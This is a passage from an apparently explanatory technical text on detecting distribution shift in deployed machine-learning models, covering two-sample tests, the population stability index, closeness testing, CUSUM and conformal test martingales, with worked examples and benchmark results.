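Z = max over z of |F̂_S(z) − F̂_T(z)|.

If the two distributions are equal and continuous, the distribution of Z depends only on the sample sizes. The p-value therefore comes from a known distribution, named after Kolmogorov, whatever the data look like. For samples of n and m cases and α = 0.05, the test fires when Z exceeds about

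1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m).

With 100 cases in each sample, the threshold is 0.19. Enlarging the reference sample to 2,000 cases lowers it to 0.14, but enlarging it further barely helps because the batch still has only 100.

Most inputs have many dimensions, so one solution is to test each of the K dimensions separately and apply the Bonferroni correction, which means reporting a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α, however the dimensions depend on one another. The threshold for Z rises only slowly as K grows. With 1,000 cases in each sample, it is 0.061 for a single test, 0.077 for ten tests and 0.102 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, even though the smallest p-value must then be below about 0.00006.

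Testing each dimension separately cannot detect a change in how the dimensions vary together. Suppose two yes/no features are each "yes" half the time in both the source and target data, but they are independent in the source and always agree in the target. Each feature has the same distribution in both, although the total variation distance between the input distributions is 0.5.

For categories, such as the class that a model predicts, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each combination of sample and category with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same proportions:

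X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Under the null hypothesis, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of categories, which gives the p-value. For example, if a model predicts class 1 for 700 of 1,000 reference cases and 650 of 1,000 new ones, the expected count for class 1 is 675 in each sample, X² is about 5.7, and the p-value is about 0.017.

### Tests on all dimensions together

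Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel, a function κ that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues used κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The statistic is

MMD² = average κ within the source sample + average κ within the target sample − 2 × average κ between the samples,

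where the averages within a sample leave out the comparison of each point with itself. If the distributions are equal, two points from different samples are on average as similar as two points from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, called characteristic, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the original. This works because, under the null hypothesis, it makes no difference which points are called "source" and which "target". The test is slow on large samples. As *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes, the running time grows with the square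 of the sample size, so ten times the data takes about a hundred times as long.

The domain classifier, which the last section used to estimate a distance, can also test for shift. Rabanser and colleagues split both samples in half, trained a classifier on the first halves to tell source from target, and counted its correct answers on the second halves. If the distributions are equal and the held-out data contain as many source cases as target cases, the classifier can do no better than guess, so its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, which gives the p-value. At α = 0.05, the test requires at least 61 correct answers out of 100, or 532 out of 1,000. The balance matters because with twice as many source cases, a classifier that labeled every case "source" would be right 67% of the time.

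The best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2 on balanced data, where TV is the total variation distance between the input distributions. If that distance is 0.03, even the best classifier is only 51.5% accurate, and it would take about 4,300 held-out cases to show that this is significantly better than chance.

### The population stability index

Banks were comparing samples in this way before anyone wrote about black-box classifiers. They score customers with models of the probability of default, called scorecards, and must wait a year or so to learn who defaulted. In the meantime they check whether the customers still resemble those in the development data. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index, or PSI, as the most widely used measure. For an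 attribute with k groups, let q_j be the share of group j at development and P_j its share now. Then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) log(P_j / q_j).

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. These thresholds don't correspond to a fixed false alarm rate, because they don't depend on the number of customers or groups. If nothing has changed and we treat the development shares as exact, the PSI multiplied by the number of customers approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of groups. With ten groups and a batch of 100 customers, the PSI therefore exceeds 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time. With 10,000 customers, it stays below 0.0017 in 95% of unshifted batches, so a PSI of 0.09 would be overwhelming evidence of a change even though it is below the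 0.1 threshold.

A low PSI also doesn't guarantee that the scorecard still works. If a group grows from 1% to 3% of customers, the PSI is only about 0.02, even if the scorecard is badly wrong about that group. The PSI becomes infinite if a group disappears altogether, and a high value may have a trivial explanation. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats frequent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. When a new lender looks up the whole population for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry, but nobody has become less likely to repay. The PSI cannot distinguish such a change in the records from a population shift.

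### What the benchmark found

Rabanser and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They left the reference data unchanged and altered the test set in several ways. They added random noise to the images, or rotated, moved and enlarged them, each at three strengths. They also used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to mislead the classifier. A "knock-out" shift removed images of one class. Two further shifts combined altered images with either a knock-out or a test set containing only that class. For most shifts, the researchers set the share of affected images to 10%, 50% and 100% in turn. They tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images at a significance level of 0.05 and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

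They compared raw pixels with several shorter representations. One came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, here 32, and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. Others came from an ordinary classifier for the ten classes, using either its softmax outputs (the probabilities it assigns to the classes) or only the class it predicts. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that some of these methods detected.

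| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
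| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |

Separate tests on the softmax outputs did best overall. The researchers were surprised that separate tests could match MMD despite such a heavy correction, but this is less surprising given that the threshold for Z rises slowly as the number of tests grows. The domain classifier detected only 1% of shifts from ten images. It has to learn the difference from half the data before it can test for it on the other half, which is hard with few images.

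Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With softmax outputs and 100 images, the tests detected 67% of medium rotations, movements and enlargements, but only 7% of knock-outs. Even with 10,000 images, they detected only 10% of the shifts with the weakest noise. From 100 images, they detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images, against 64% of those that affected all of them. An average such as 47% therefore depends on the mixture of simulated shifts, and a hospital or a bank will face a different mixture. When nothing has shifted, a test at level 0.05 reports a shift only 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 30% indicates some power, although the paper uses "better than chance" for rates above 50%.

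### Why classifier outputs work, and what they miss

Under label shift, the case for using a classifier's outputs is mathematical. In the two-class example, a classifier that errs on a fraction e₁ of class 1 and e₀ of class 0 predicts class 1 for a share π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀ of the cases. Label shift leaves e₁ and e₀ alone, so when the true share moves from π_S to π_T, the predicted share changes by

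(π_T − π_S)(1 − e₁ − e₀).

This is zero only if the true share stays the same or if e₁ + e₀ = 1, in which case the predictions are independent of the class. In the example with centres at ±1, the predicted share falls from 73% to 47% when the true share falls from 70% to 30%. Lipton, Wang and Smola proved the result for any number of classes, provided that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class.

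No such guarantee covers other shifts, and the good results on altered images were empirical. One plausible reason for them is that ten outputs require a much milder correction than 784 pixels. Another is that training has already discarded much of the variation that doesn't matter for the task. A blurred or rotated image also tends to lower a classifier's confidence, which changes the probabilities even when the predicted class stays the same. This may be why the probabilities detected twice as many shifts as the predicted class did from 100 images. The model computes the probabilities anyway, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

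Testing outputs can miss a shift because many different inputs produce the same output. Ginsberg and colleagues note that a test on a representation that cannot be inverted cannot guarantee catching every covariate shift. Missing a shift is sometimes an advantage. If the points in the two-class example all moved along the second coordinate, which the model ignores, neither its outputs nor its error would change. But a shift that the outputs miss can also be harmful. Suppose a model produces the same mixture of probabilities on images from two scanners, but is right 95% of the time on one and 70% on the other. If the hospital moves all its patients to the second scanner, the error rises from about 5% to 30%, while the mixture of outputs stays the same.

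Roschewitz and colleagues measured this weakness on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, repeating each comparison 200 times with fresh samples. They used two kinds of detector. The output detector ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs, and the feature detector ran MMD on features from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. When the prevalence of disease changed, the output detector worked better than the feature detector did with any encoder. When the proportion of women among the X-ray patients changed, the output detector found less than 5% of the shifts, no more than the false alarm rate. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, it found 25% of the shifts from samples of 250 examinations, while the feature detector found at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

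The encoders that best detected subtle changes were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from images without labels and so weren't specialized for a particular task. The researchers therefore proposed using both detectors. For C classes this gives C + 1 p-values, one per output and one from MMD, with a Bonferroni correction over all of them. Each test loses a little power, since with two classes each p-value must be below 0.017 instead of 0.025, but the combination detects changes that either detector alone tends to miss.

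The same pairing appears outside medicine. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor for safety classifiers that runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on their scores and MMD on their embeddings, the internal representations from which the classifiers compute the scores. Because it uses the embeddings, MMD can detect input changes that leave the distribution of scores the same.

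### Newer comparisons

More recent results do not support a single ranking of the tests. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports on experiments in which domain classifiers consistently beat MMD with a learned kernel and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs. But Roschewitz and colleagues left domain classifiers out of their comparison because a new one must be trained for every batch, which they consider impractical for continuous monitoring.

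*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran the protocol of Rabanser and colleagues and reported median p-values. When rotations, movements and enlargements affected every image, both MMD and separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests gave significant results from 200 images. When only 10% of images were affected, neither method did at any sample size. The separate tests detected knock-outs only with 10,000 images, and only if at least half of the class was removed. MMD detected them from 500 images, but only when the whole class was removed. These results match the original study's finding that knock-outs and partial shifts are hard to detect. Adversarial examples were the hardest shift to detect in the rerun, and the separate tests never detected them in the median run, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had detected 83% of them from 1,000 images with softmax outputs. The difficulty of detecting adversarial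 examples therefore depends on the set-up, and a detection rate from one set-up may not carry over to another.

MMD did much worse in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which compared detectors under continuous monitoring, where the test runs again on each day's data. With default kernel settings, MMD gave very few false alarms but also detected almost none of the changes, each of which affected a single variable. This is probably because the kernel depends on the distance over all variables, so a change in one makes little difference to the total. The domain classifier detected only larger shifts, and on at most 46% of the days they were present.

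MMD can also miss differences in spread when batches are small. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) used MMD on a classifier's internal features to look for adversarial examples. The power was 91% with batches of 100, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. The features of adversarial examples were more spread out than those of ordinary images, but the MMD values for the two largely overlapped. MMD with a characteristic kernel can detect differences in spread if there are enough data, so the problem is the size of the batches. The researchers propose adding statistics that measure spread directly. With these, the power was close to 100% for attacks of moderate strength in batches of ten or more. Knowing what kind of change to expect therefore helps, although they warn that a harmless change in spread may set off the same test.

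### Significant but harmless

All these tests check for any difference, and with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold at the 0.05 level falls from about 0.061 with 1,000 cases per sample to about 0.0019 with a million. At the larger sample size, the test would usually detect a shift if just 0.3% of cases moved from below the median to above it.

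Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from banking, where a large lender may score millions of customers a month. Men make up 50% of 100,000 customers when the scorecard is developed and 50.5% of another 100,000 when it is reviewed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would have to reject the hypothesis that the population is stable, even though most practitioners would ignore the change. That calculation treats the development shares as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual level. But if nothing else about the customers has changed, the total variation distance is 0.005, and the scorecard's error rate can't have moved by more than half a percentage point.

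Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, one of the most widely used data sets in machine learning. Users generally assume that this split is random. The images that the domain classifier scored as most distinctive included many sixes, and on average the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A direct comparison of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose the sixes after looking at the data, which makes a p-value smaller than it should be, but this one would still be far below the threshold after a further correction for ten digits. They judged the shift harmless after checking the digit classifier's predictions against the true labels of the most distinctive images.

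A large shift can also be harmless, as an experiment with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, showed. The source contained views from 0° to 175° and the target contained views from 180° to 355°, so the classifier was trained without views of the far side of any object. The tests detected a clear shift between these two sets, and correctly found none when the researchers shuffled all the angles together. The classifier's accuracy did not suffer in either case.

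A harmful shift can be harder to detect than a benign one. In the two-class example, the fall in the share of class 1 from 0.7 to 0.3 was benign with centres at ±2 and harmful with centres at ±1. But the largest gap between the source and target distributions of the first coordinate, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test estimates, is 0.38 with centres at ±2 and only 0.27 with centres at ±1, so detecting the harmful shift takes about twice as many cases. Well-separated clusters are easier to classify, and changes in their proportions are easier to detect. With only 20 cases in each sample, the test's threshold is about 0.43, and it would usually miss both shifts.

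### Allowing for a stated distance

A user who can accept a small difference can specify that in advance. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss several measures that, unlike a p-value, do not become more extreme just because there are more data. One is the largest relative change in any group's share, which the bank compares with a limit it chooses. This measure tends to be too sensitive to changes in small groups, where a few customers can make a large relative difference. Another is the overlap between two distributions, Σ min(q_j, P_j), which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. In the example of the male customers, the overlap is 0.995. These measures are easy to explain, but on their own they don't show how far the observed value might be off by chance.

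Closeness testing allows for a tolerance while controlling false alarms. For a distance d and a tolerance ε, the null hypothesis is that d(P_S, P_T) ≤ ε, rather than that the distributions are equal. The test fires only if the data show that the distance is greater than ε. Most earlier methods used the total variation distance and handled only data with a finite number of possible values. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, extended the idea to images and other complex data with a version of MMD.

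The change of hypothesis rules out the permutation test. Shuffling the two samples together produces groups with no systematic difference between them, so it shows how the statistic behaves at a distance of zero. With enough data, a threshold obtained in this way would fire on differences that the user has declared acceptable. Zhou and colleagues instead work out how the estimate varies when the true distance is exactly ε, the hardest case that the null hypothesis allows. For large samples of m cases each, the estimate then approximately follows a normal distribution around ε, and the test fires when it exceeds

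ε + 1.645 × σ̂ / √m

at α = 0.05, where σ̂ is an estimate of the variability computed from the two samples. As m grows, the threshold shrinks towards ε, whereas in an ordinary two-sample test it shrinks towards zero.

The distance itself is a rescaled MMD. Zhou and colleagues noticed that pairs of distributions with the same MMD could give quite different p-values in samples of 50, with smaller p-values when the points in each distribution were more alike. They therefore define

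NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − s_S − s_T),

where K is the largest value the kernel can take, and s_S and s_T are the average similarities between two random points from the source and from the target. Tightly clustered distributions have large values of s, which makes the denominator smaller and the distance larger. The result always lies between 0 and 1. In their main comparison on five data sets, the gain in average power over plain MMD was modest, between 0.3 and 2.7 percentage points.

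Few users will know whether a NAMMD of 0.1 is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance, ε, to the distance between two data sets across which the model is known to work well enough, or adding noise to the source data until the change is no longer negligible. The number of cases required grows with 1/(d − ε)², where d is the true distance, so halving the excess over the tolerance quadruples the sample. Their theorem guarantees 80% power for an excess of 0.1 with about 6,150 cases in each sample, but this bound is cautious, and the test often succeeded with far fewer in their experiments.

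In one experiment, researchers compared ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a newer version called ImageNet-V2. They sorted the 1,000 classes by how much a classifier's average confidence differed between the two versions and divided them into ten groups. They set the test's tolerance to 0.186, the average difference in one of the groups. With samples of 150 images, the test reported a shift about 5% of the time for groups with the same or a smaller difference, as it should, and more often for groups with a larger one.

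In another experiment, the test ranked four ImageNet variants in the same order as their loss of accuracy. This result is harder to assess, because the reported loss for ImageNet-V2 is 0.751. If that were a plain difference in accuracy, even a model that was always right on ImageNet would be right on only about a quarter of the ImageNet-V2 images, which seems far too low for a data set made to resemble the original.

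Closeness tests remove alarms about trivial differences, but a non-significant result proves little when there are few data. Zhou and colleagues suggest reading such a result as "within tolerance", yet a small sample will rarely produce a significant result even if the true distance is well above the tolerance, ε. To show that two distributions are close, one would have to reverse the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is a distance greater than ε and the data must reject it.

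The other limitation is that the tolerance applies to a distance between inputs rather than to the risk. The model with centres at ±1 has a source error of 13.9%. If the share of class 1 rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the error falls to 8.8%. If the share drops to 0.45, the error rises to 19.0%, an increase that exceeds a tolerance of five points. Both changes move the share by 0.25, so they produce the same total variation distance, Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and MMD between source and target inputs, and no choice of ε for any of these distances can separate the harmful change from the beneficial one.

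## Watching a data stream for change

A deployed model makes predictions continuously, and a shift can begin at any time. The tests in the last section limit the chance of a false alarm on a single batch. Someone who checks the model every hour needs to limit that chance across all the checks, and to know how long a real change is likely to go unnoticed.

### Why repeating a batch test fails

Suppose a team tests each hour's inputs at a significance level of 0.05. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day's 24 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%. Over a week, the chance exceeds 99.9%.

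The team could instead rerun the test on all the data so far each time more arrive. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a sequence of ones and zeros in which each value was 1 with probability 0.6. They computed an ordinary lower confidence limit for the mean, designed to exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The limit met that target at any single sample size fixed in advance. But when they recomputed it as the sample grew, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true mean at least once soon passed 10%.

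The obvious remedy is a Bonferroni correction for the number of looks. With 24 looks, each test must use a significance level of about 0.002. A typical one-sided test then needs about 2.2 times as many cases per batch to keep 80% power against the same change.

A deployment with no fixed end needs an infinite series of levels that add up to the total. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared a series that halves the level at every look with one that makes it proportional to 1/i² at the i-th look. If the total is 0.05, the 24th look gets about 3 in a billion under halving and 1 in 19,000 under the 1/i² series. In their simulation, with a look after every 25 values, halving the level cancels the benefit of the extra data, so the confidence limit stays about 0.115 below the sample mean however long the sequence runs. The 1/i² series lets the limit tighten, but it was still looser at every sample size than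 a limit based on betting, explained below. Both corrections give looser limits than necessary because they add up the error rates as if no two tests ever gave a false alarm together, but tests that share most of their data often do.

### Run length and detection delay

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use two standard measures of a monitor's performance. Let T be the number of observations before the change and τ the observation at which the alarm sounds. The average run length, E_∞[τ], is the expected time to a false alarm if nothing ever changes. For example, an hourly test at level 0.05 has an average run length of 20 hours. The average detection delay, E_T[max(τ − T, 0)], is the expected number of observations between the change and the alarm.

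A stricter guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. No monitor can have both a finite average run length and a probability of false alarm below 1 (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*). If the probability is below 1, the monitor sometimes runs forever without a false alarm, which makes its average run length infinite. The stricter guarantee suits an alarm that takes a model out of service, while an occasional false alarm is tolerable if an engineer can check it in ten minutes.

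A rule can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm immediately half the time and after 2,000 observations the other half has an average run length of about 1,000. Few users would accept such a rule, so a limit on early false alarms is also useful. The method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas guarantees that the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ, where γ is the guaranteed average run length.

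Raising a monitor's threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. In 1971 Lorden studied this trade-off using the worst-case delay, which allows for the least convenient time of change and the least convenient data before it. For long run lengths, the shortest achievable delay grows like

log(γ) / D, where D = E_T[log(p_T(X) / p_S(X))].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence each observation after the change gives, on average, for the new distribution over the old one. The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so each tenfold increase in run length adds the same number of observations to the delay.

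### The cumulative sum procedure

Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. In its basic form it requires the distribution before the change, p₀, and the distribution after it, p₁. It then works as follows:

1. Start with W₀ = 0.
2. For each observation x_t, compute the log-likelihood ratio ℓ_t = log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)), which is positive if x_t is more probable after the change.
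3. Update the sum, but never let it fall below zero: W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t).
4. Sound the alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a classifier gives low-confidence predictions on 10% of its inputs, and a team wants to know if that share rises to 20%. Each low-confidence input adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.693 to the sum, and every other input adds ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118, but the sum can't fall below 0. If the sum starts at 0 and the first four inputs are normal, low, normal and low, its next four values are 0, 0.69, 0.58 and 1.27.

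Before the change, the average contribution is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 ≈ −0.037, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ +0.044. With a threshold of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, the alarm comes after roughly 6.91/0.0444 ≈ 156 observations. Ten low-confidence inputs in a row would trigger it immediately.

Without the floor at zero, the sum would be at about −367 after 10,000 unshifted inputs, and it would then take more than 8,000 shifted inputs to bring it back to zero.

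A threshold of ln 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. Lorden's argument, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also use, treats the procedure as a series of tests, one starting at each observation. If each test has a probability of at most δ of ever giving a false alarm, and the procedure raises an alarm as soon as any test does, the average run length is at least 1/δ. Here δ is 1/1,000, for a reason given in the next subsection. The true average run length for these shares is about 37,000, well above the guaranteed minimum. Raising the guarantee from 1,000 to 10,000 would delay detection by about 52 observations.

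The weak point is that the user must specify both distributions. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) calls these assumptions very strong and notes that users usually don't know what the change will look like. In the example, the average contribution is positive only if the share of low-confidence inputs exceeds about 14.5%. If the share rises from 10% to 14%, the sum still drifts down, so the monitor may take a very long time to detect the change. If the share was 15% from the start and the team misjudged it, the sum drifts up and the alarm sounds even though nothing has changed.

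### Betting against the null hypothesis

The same calculation also describes a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that 10% of inputs are low-confidence. Each low-confidence input doubles the wealth, and every other input multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair, because the expected multiple of wealth per input is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

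A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A test martingale is one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative when the null hypothesis is true, like this gambler's wealth. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis because nobody can expect to get rich from fair bets. Ville's inequality (1939) makes this precise. For any c > 1,

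P(the wealth M_t ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c under the null hypothesis.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. The bets are fair, so the expected wealth at any later time is still 1. If the gambler has stopped with probability q, the expected wealth is at least q × c, so q can't exceed 1/c. With the alarm set at a wealth of 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone looks. The tests that make up the CUSUM procedure raise the alarm at a wealth of 1,000, which gives the δ of 1/1,000 used above.

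This guarantee depends only on the null hypothesis. If the gambler bets on a rise to 20% and the share rises to 30%, the bets are not optimal, but false alarms are still under control. A gambler unsure about the size of the change can divide the initial wealth among several bets, since the total wealth is still a test martingale.

### Confidence sequences

The counterpart in estimation is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for an unknown quantity θ such that

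P(θ lies in C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this coverage only at a single sample size fixed in advance. One way to build a confidence sequence is to run a separate test martingale against every value of θ and discard a value once its martingale reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever discarding the true value is at most α.

Continuous validity makes the intervals wider. For normally distributed observations with variance 1, Shekhar and Ramdas give the interval

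sample mean ± 1.7 × √((log log(2t) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t).

With α = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 observations is 0.130, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary interval. After a million observations, the margin is still only about 2.2 times that of an ordinary interval.

Shekhar and Ramdas turn confidence sequences into change detectors. Their simpler detector fires when the current interval no longer overlaps some earlier one. Without a change, this can happen only if the sequence has missed the true value, so the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most α. But each interval uses all the data so far, so old observations dilute the new ones, and the delay in detecting late changes grows roughly with √T. Their main detector also builds a confidence sequence backwards from the latest observation and fires when the forward and backward sequences are inconsistent. It guarantees an average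 run length of at least 1/(2α) instead of limiting the probability of ever giving a false alarm.

Both detectors learn the old value from the stream itself, so they cannot detect a change that comes right after the first observation. The data then look like an unchanged stream from the new distribution. The same approach can test for harm directly by using a confidence sequence for a model's average loss, as the next section explains.

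### Conformal test martingales

The bets on low-confidence inputs are fair only if exactly 10% of inputs were low-confidence before the change, and for most data nobody knows the full distribution. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by betting on ranks. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* traces their first use for change detection to Ho in 2005. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using them to decide when a model needs retraining.

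The null hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent observations from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable. The method has four steps.

A conformity score a_i reduces an observation to one number. In regression, it can be the residual y_i − ŷ_i, the true value minus the model's prediction, which requires true labels. The distance from the input to the nearest training input can also serve as the score, and it can be computed without labels.

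**Convert the score to a p-value.** The p-value shows where the new score ranks among all n scores so far, including its own:

p_n = (number of scores below a_n + θ_n × number equal to a_n) / n,

where θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The sequence starts with a calibration set of held-out source cases. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution.

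**Bet on the p-value.** Vovk and colleagues use the three bets

f_ε(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1.

The bet with ε = −1 profits from low p-values, the one with ε = 1 profits from high ones, and ε = 0 means not betting. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money on the ε = −1 bet by 1.4 and the money on the ε = 1 bet by 0.6. The Simple Jumper strategy starts with a third of the capital on each bet. Before every observation, it takes 1% of the money on each bet and shares the total equally among the three. This lets a successful bet grow while keeping some money on the others.

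The detector raises an alarm when the capital S_n reaches a threshold such as 100. With that threshold, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. Each bet can multiply the capital by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 observations.

To test the method, the researchers trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then applied them to red ones. Each run used 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines as the shifted stream. The table shows, across 1,000 runs, how many red wines passed before the capital reached 100.

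| Conformity score | Median delay | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training input | 29 | 26 to 32 |
| Residual, neural network | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| Residual, random forest | 70 | 56 to 87 |
| Residual, support vector regression | 156 | 100 to 294 |
| Absolute residual, neural network | 88 | 62 to 143 |
| Absolute residual, random forest | 222 | 131 to 538 |
| Absolute residual, support vector regression | 720 | 300 to no alarm |

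The choice of score changed the median delay by a factor of about 25. Absolute residuals did worse than signed ones, probably because they don't show whether the model has started to predict too high or too low. In a related experiment, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wine, and its martingale also grew fastest. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one data set in which the change was sudden and complete.

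The capital can also stop growing some time after a change, and a monitor that has not raised an alarm by then may never raise one. Growth stops because every new score joins the set that later scores are ranked against, so after enough red wines, another red wine is no longer unusual. In one run with absolute residuals, the capital stopped growing about 900 observations after the change.

### When the change comes late

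Betting against a true null hypothesis usually loses money, and the losses delay the alarm when a shift does come. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the Simple Jumper's median capital after a million unshifted observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, so it would need a very long run of wins to reach the alarm threshold of 100. The bet on low-confidence inputs has the same problem. If the share of these inputs rises to 20% at the start, the wealth reaches 100 after about 104 observations. After 1,000 unshifted inputs, the wealth has typically fallen to about 10⁻¹⁶, and the same rise takes about 930 observations to trigger the alarm.

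The remedy is the one behind CUSUM, which measures growth since the most favourable starting point. Applied to a conformal test martingale, the statistic is

γ_n = max over i < n of S_n / S_i, or equivalently γ_n = (S_n / S_{n−1}) × max(γ_{n−1}, 1).

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the sum of the ratios S_n / S_i instead of their maximum. With a threshold of c, both procedures have an average run length of at least c. The recursive form is safer to program. A direct implementation of the Shiryaev–Roberts formula failed shortly before the 200,000th observation because the capital became too small for the computer to represent.

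These thresholds have to be much higher than 100. Vovk and colleagues consider a model meant to last a million observations. With the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold at a million, false alarms in simulations came after 1.125 million observations on average, but a quarter came before 320,000. For teams that plan retraining in advance, they propose a CUSUM threshold of 400,000, which gave a false alarm within the first million observations in under 1% of simulations. They also run three martingales, each calibrated on a different third of the training data, and retrain only if two of them raise an alarm. If each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two or more false alarms is at most 1.5%.

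Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that these standard conformal methods can still be slow. The delay of the plain martingale can grow in proportion to T, and the delays of the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions can grow with the square root of the guaranteed run length, rather than its logarithm. One reason is that the ratio S_n / S_i measures growth from time i but keeps the gambler's division of capital at that time. After a long quiet period, nearly all the capital may be in the account that isn't used for betting. The Simple Jumper's regular redistribution should limit this problem, but a strategy that divides its capital only once remains exposed to it.

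Their solution is to start a new gambler at every observation, with the initial capital divided afresh, and combine the results with fixed weights. If the weights add up to at most 1, the method limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm. If every weight is 1, it guarantees an average run length. When the scores are also learned from the data, the delay for late changes approaches log(γ)/D, the same leading term as for a detector that knows both distributions. In one simulation, the mean of a normal distribution rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the restarted method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than the plain martingale. That simulation used one fixed bet and 50 streams, and the theory describes the limit as T grows, so the gain in an ordinary deployment could be much smaller.

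### Alarms about harmless changes

A conformal test martingale can grow after any departure from exchangeability, including a harmless one. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise this problem, and better betting does not solve it. If a model's errors become smaller, for example, the new absolute residuals rank low among the earlier ones and the p-values cluster near 0. A gambler who bets on low p-values then makes a profit, so the improvement in the model sets off the alarm.

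The order of the data can also cause an alarm. If a hospital sees routine appointments in the morning and emergencies at night, its patients are not exchangeable over the day, even if every day follows this pattern. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches. This removes such patterns within a batch, but each batch must fill before its observations can be added.

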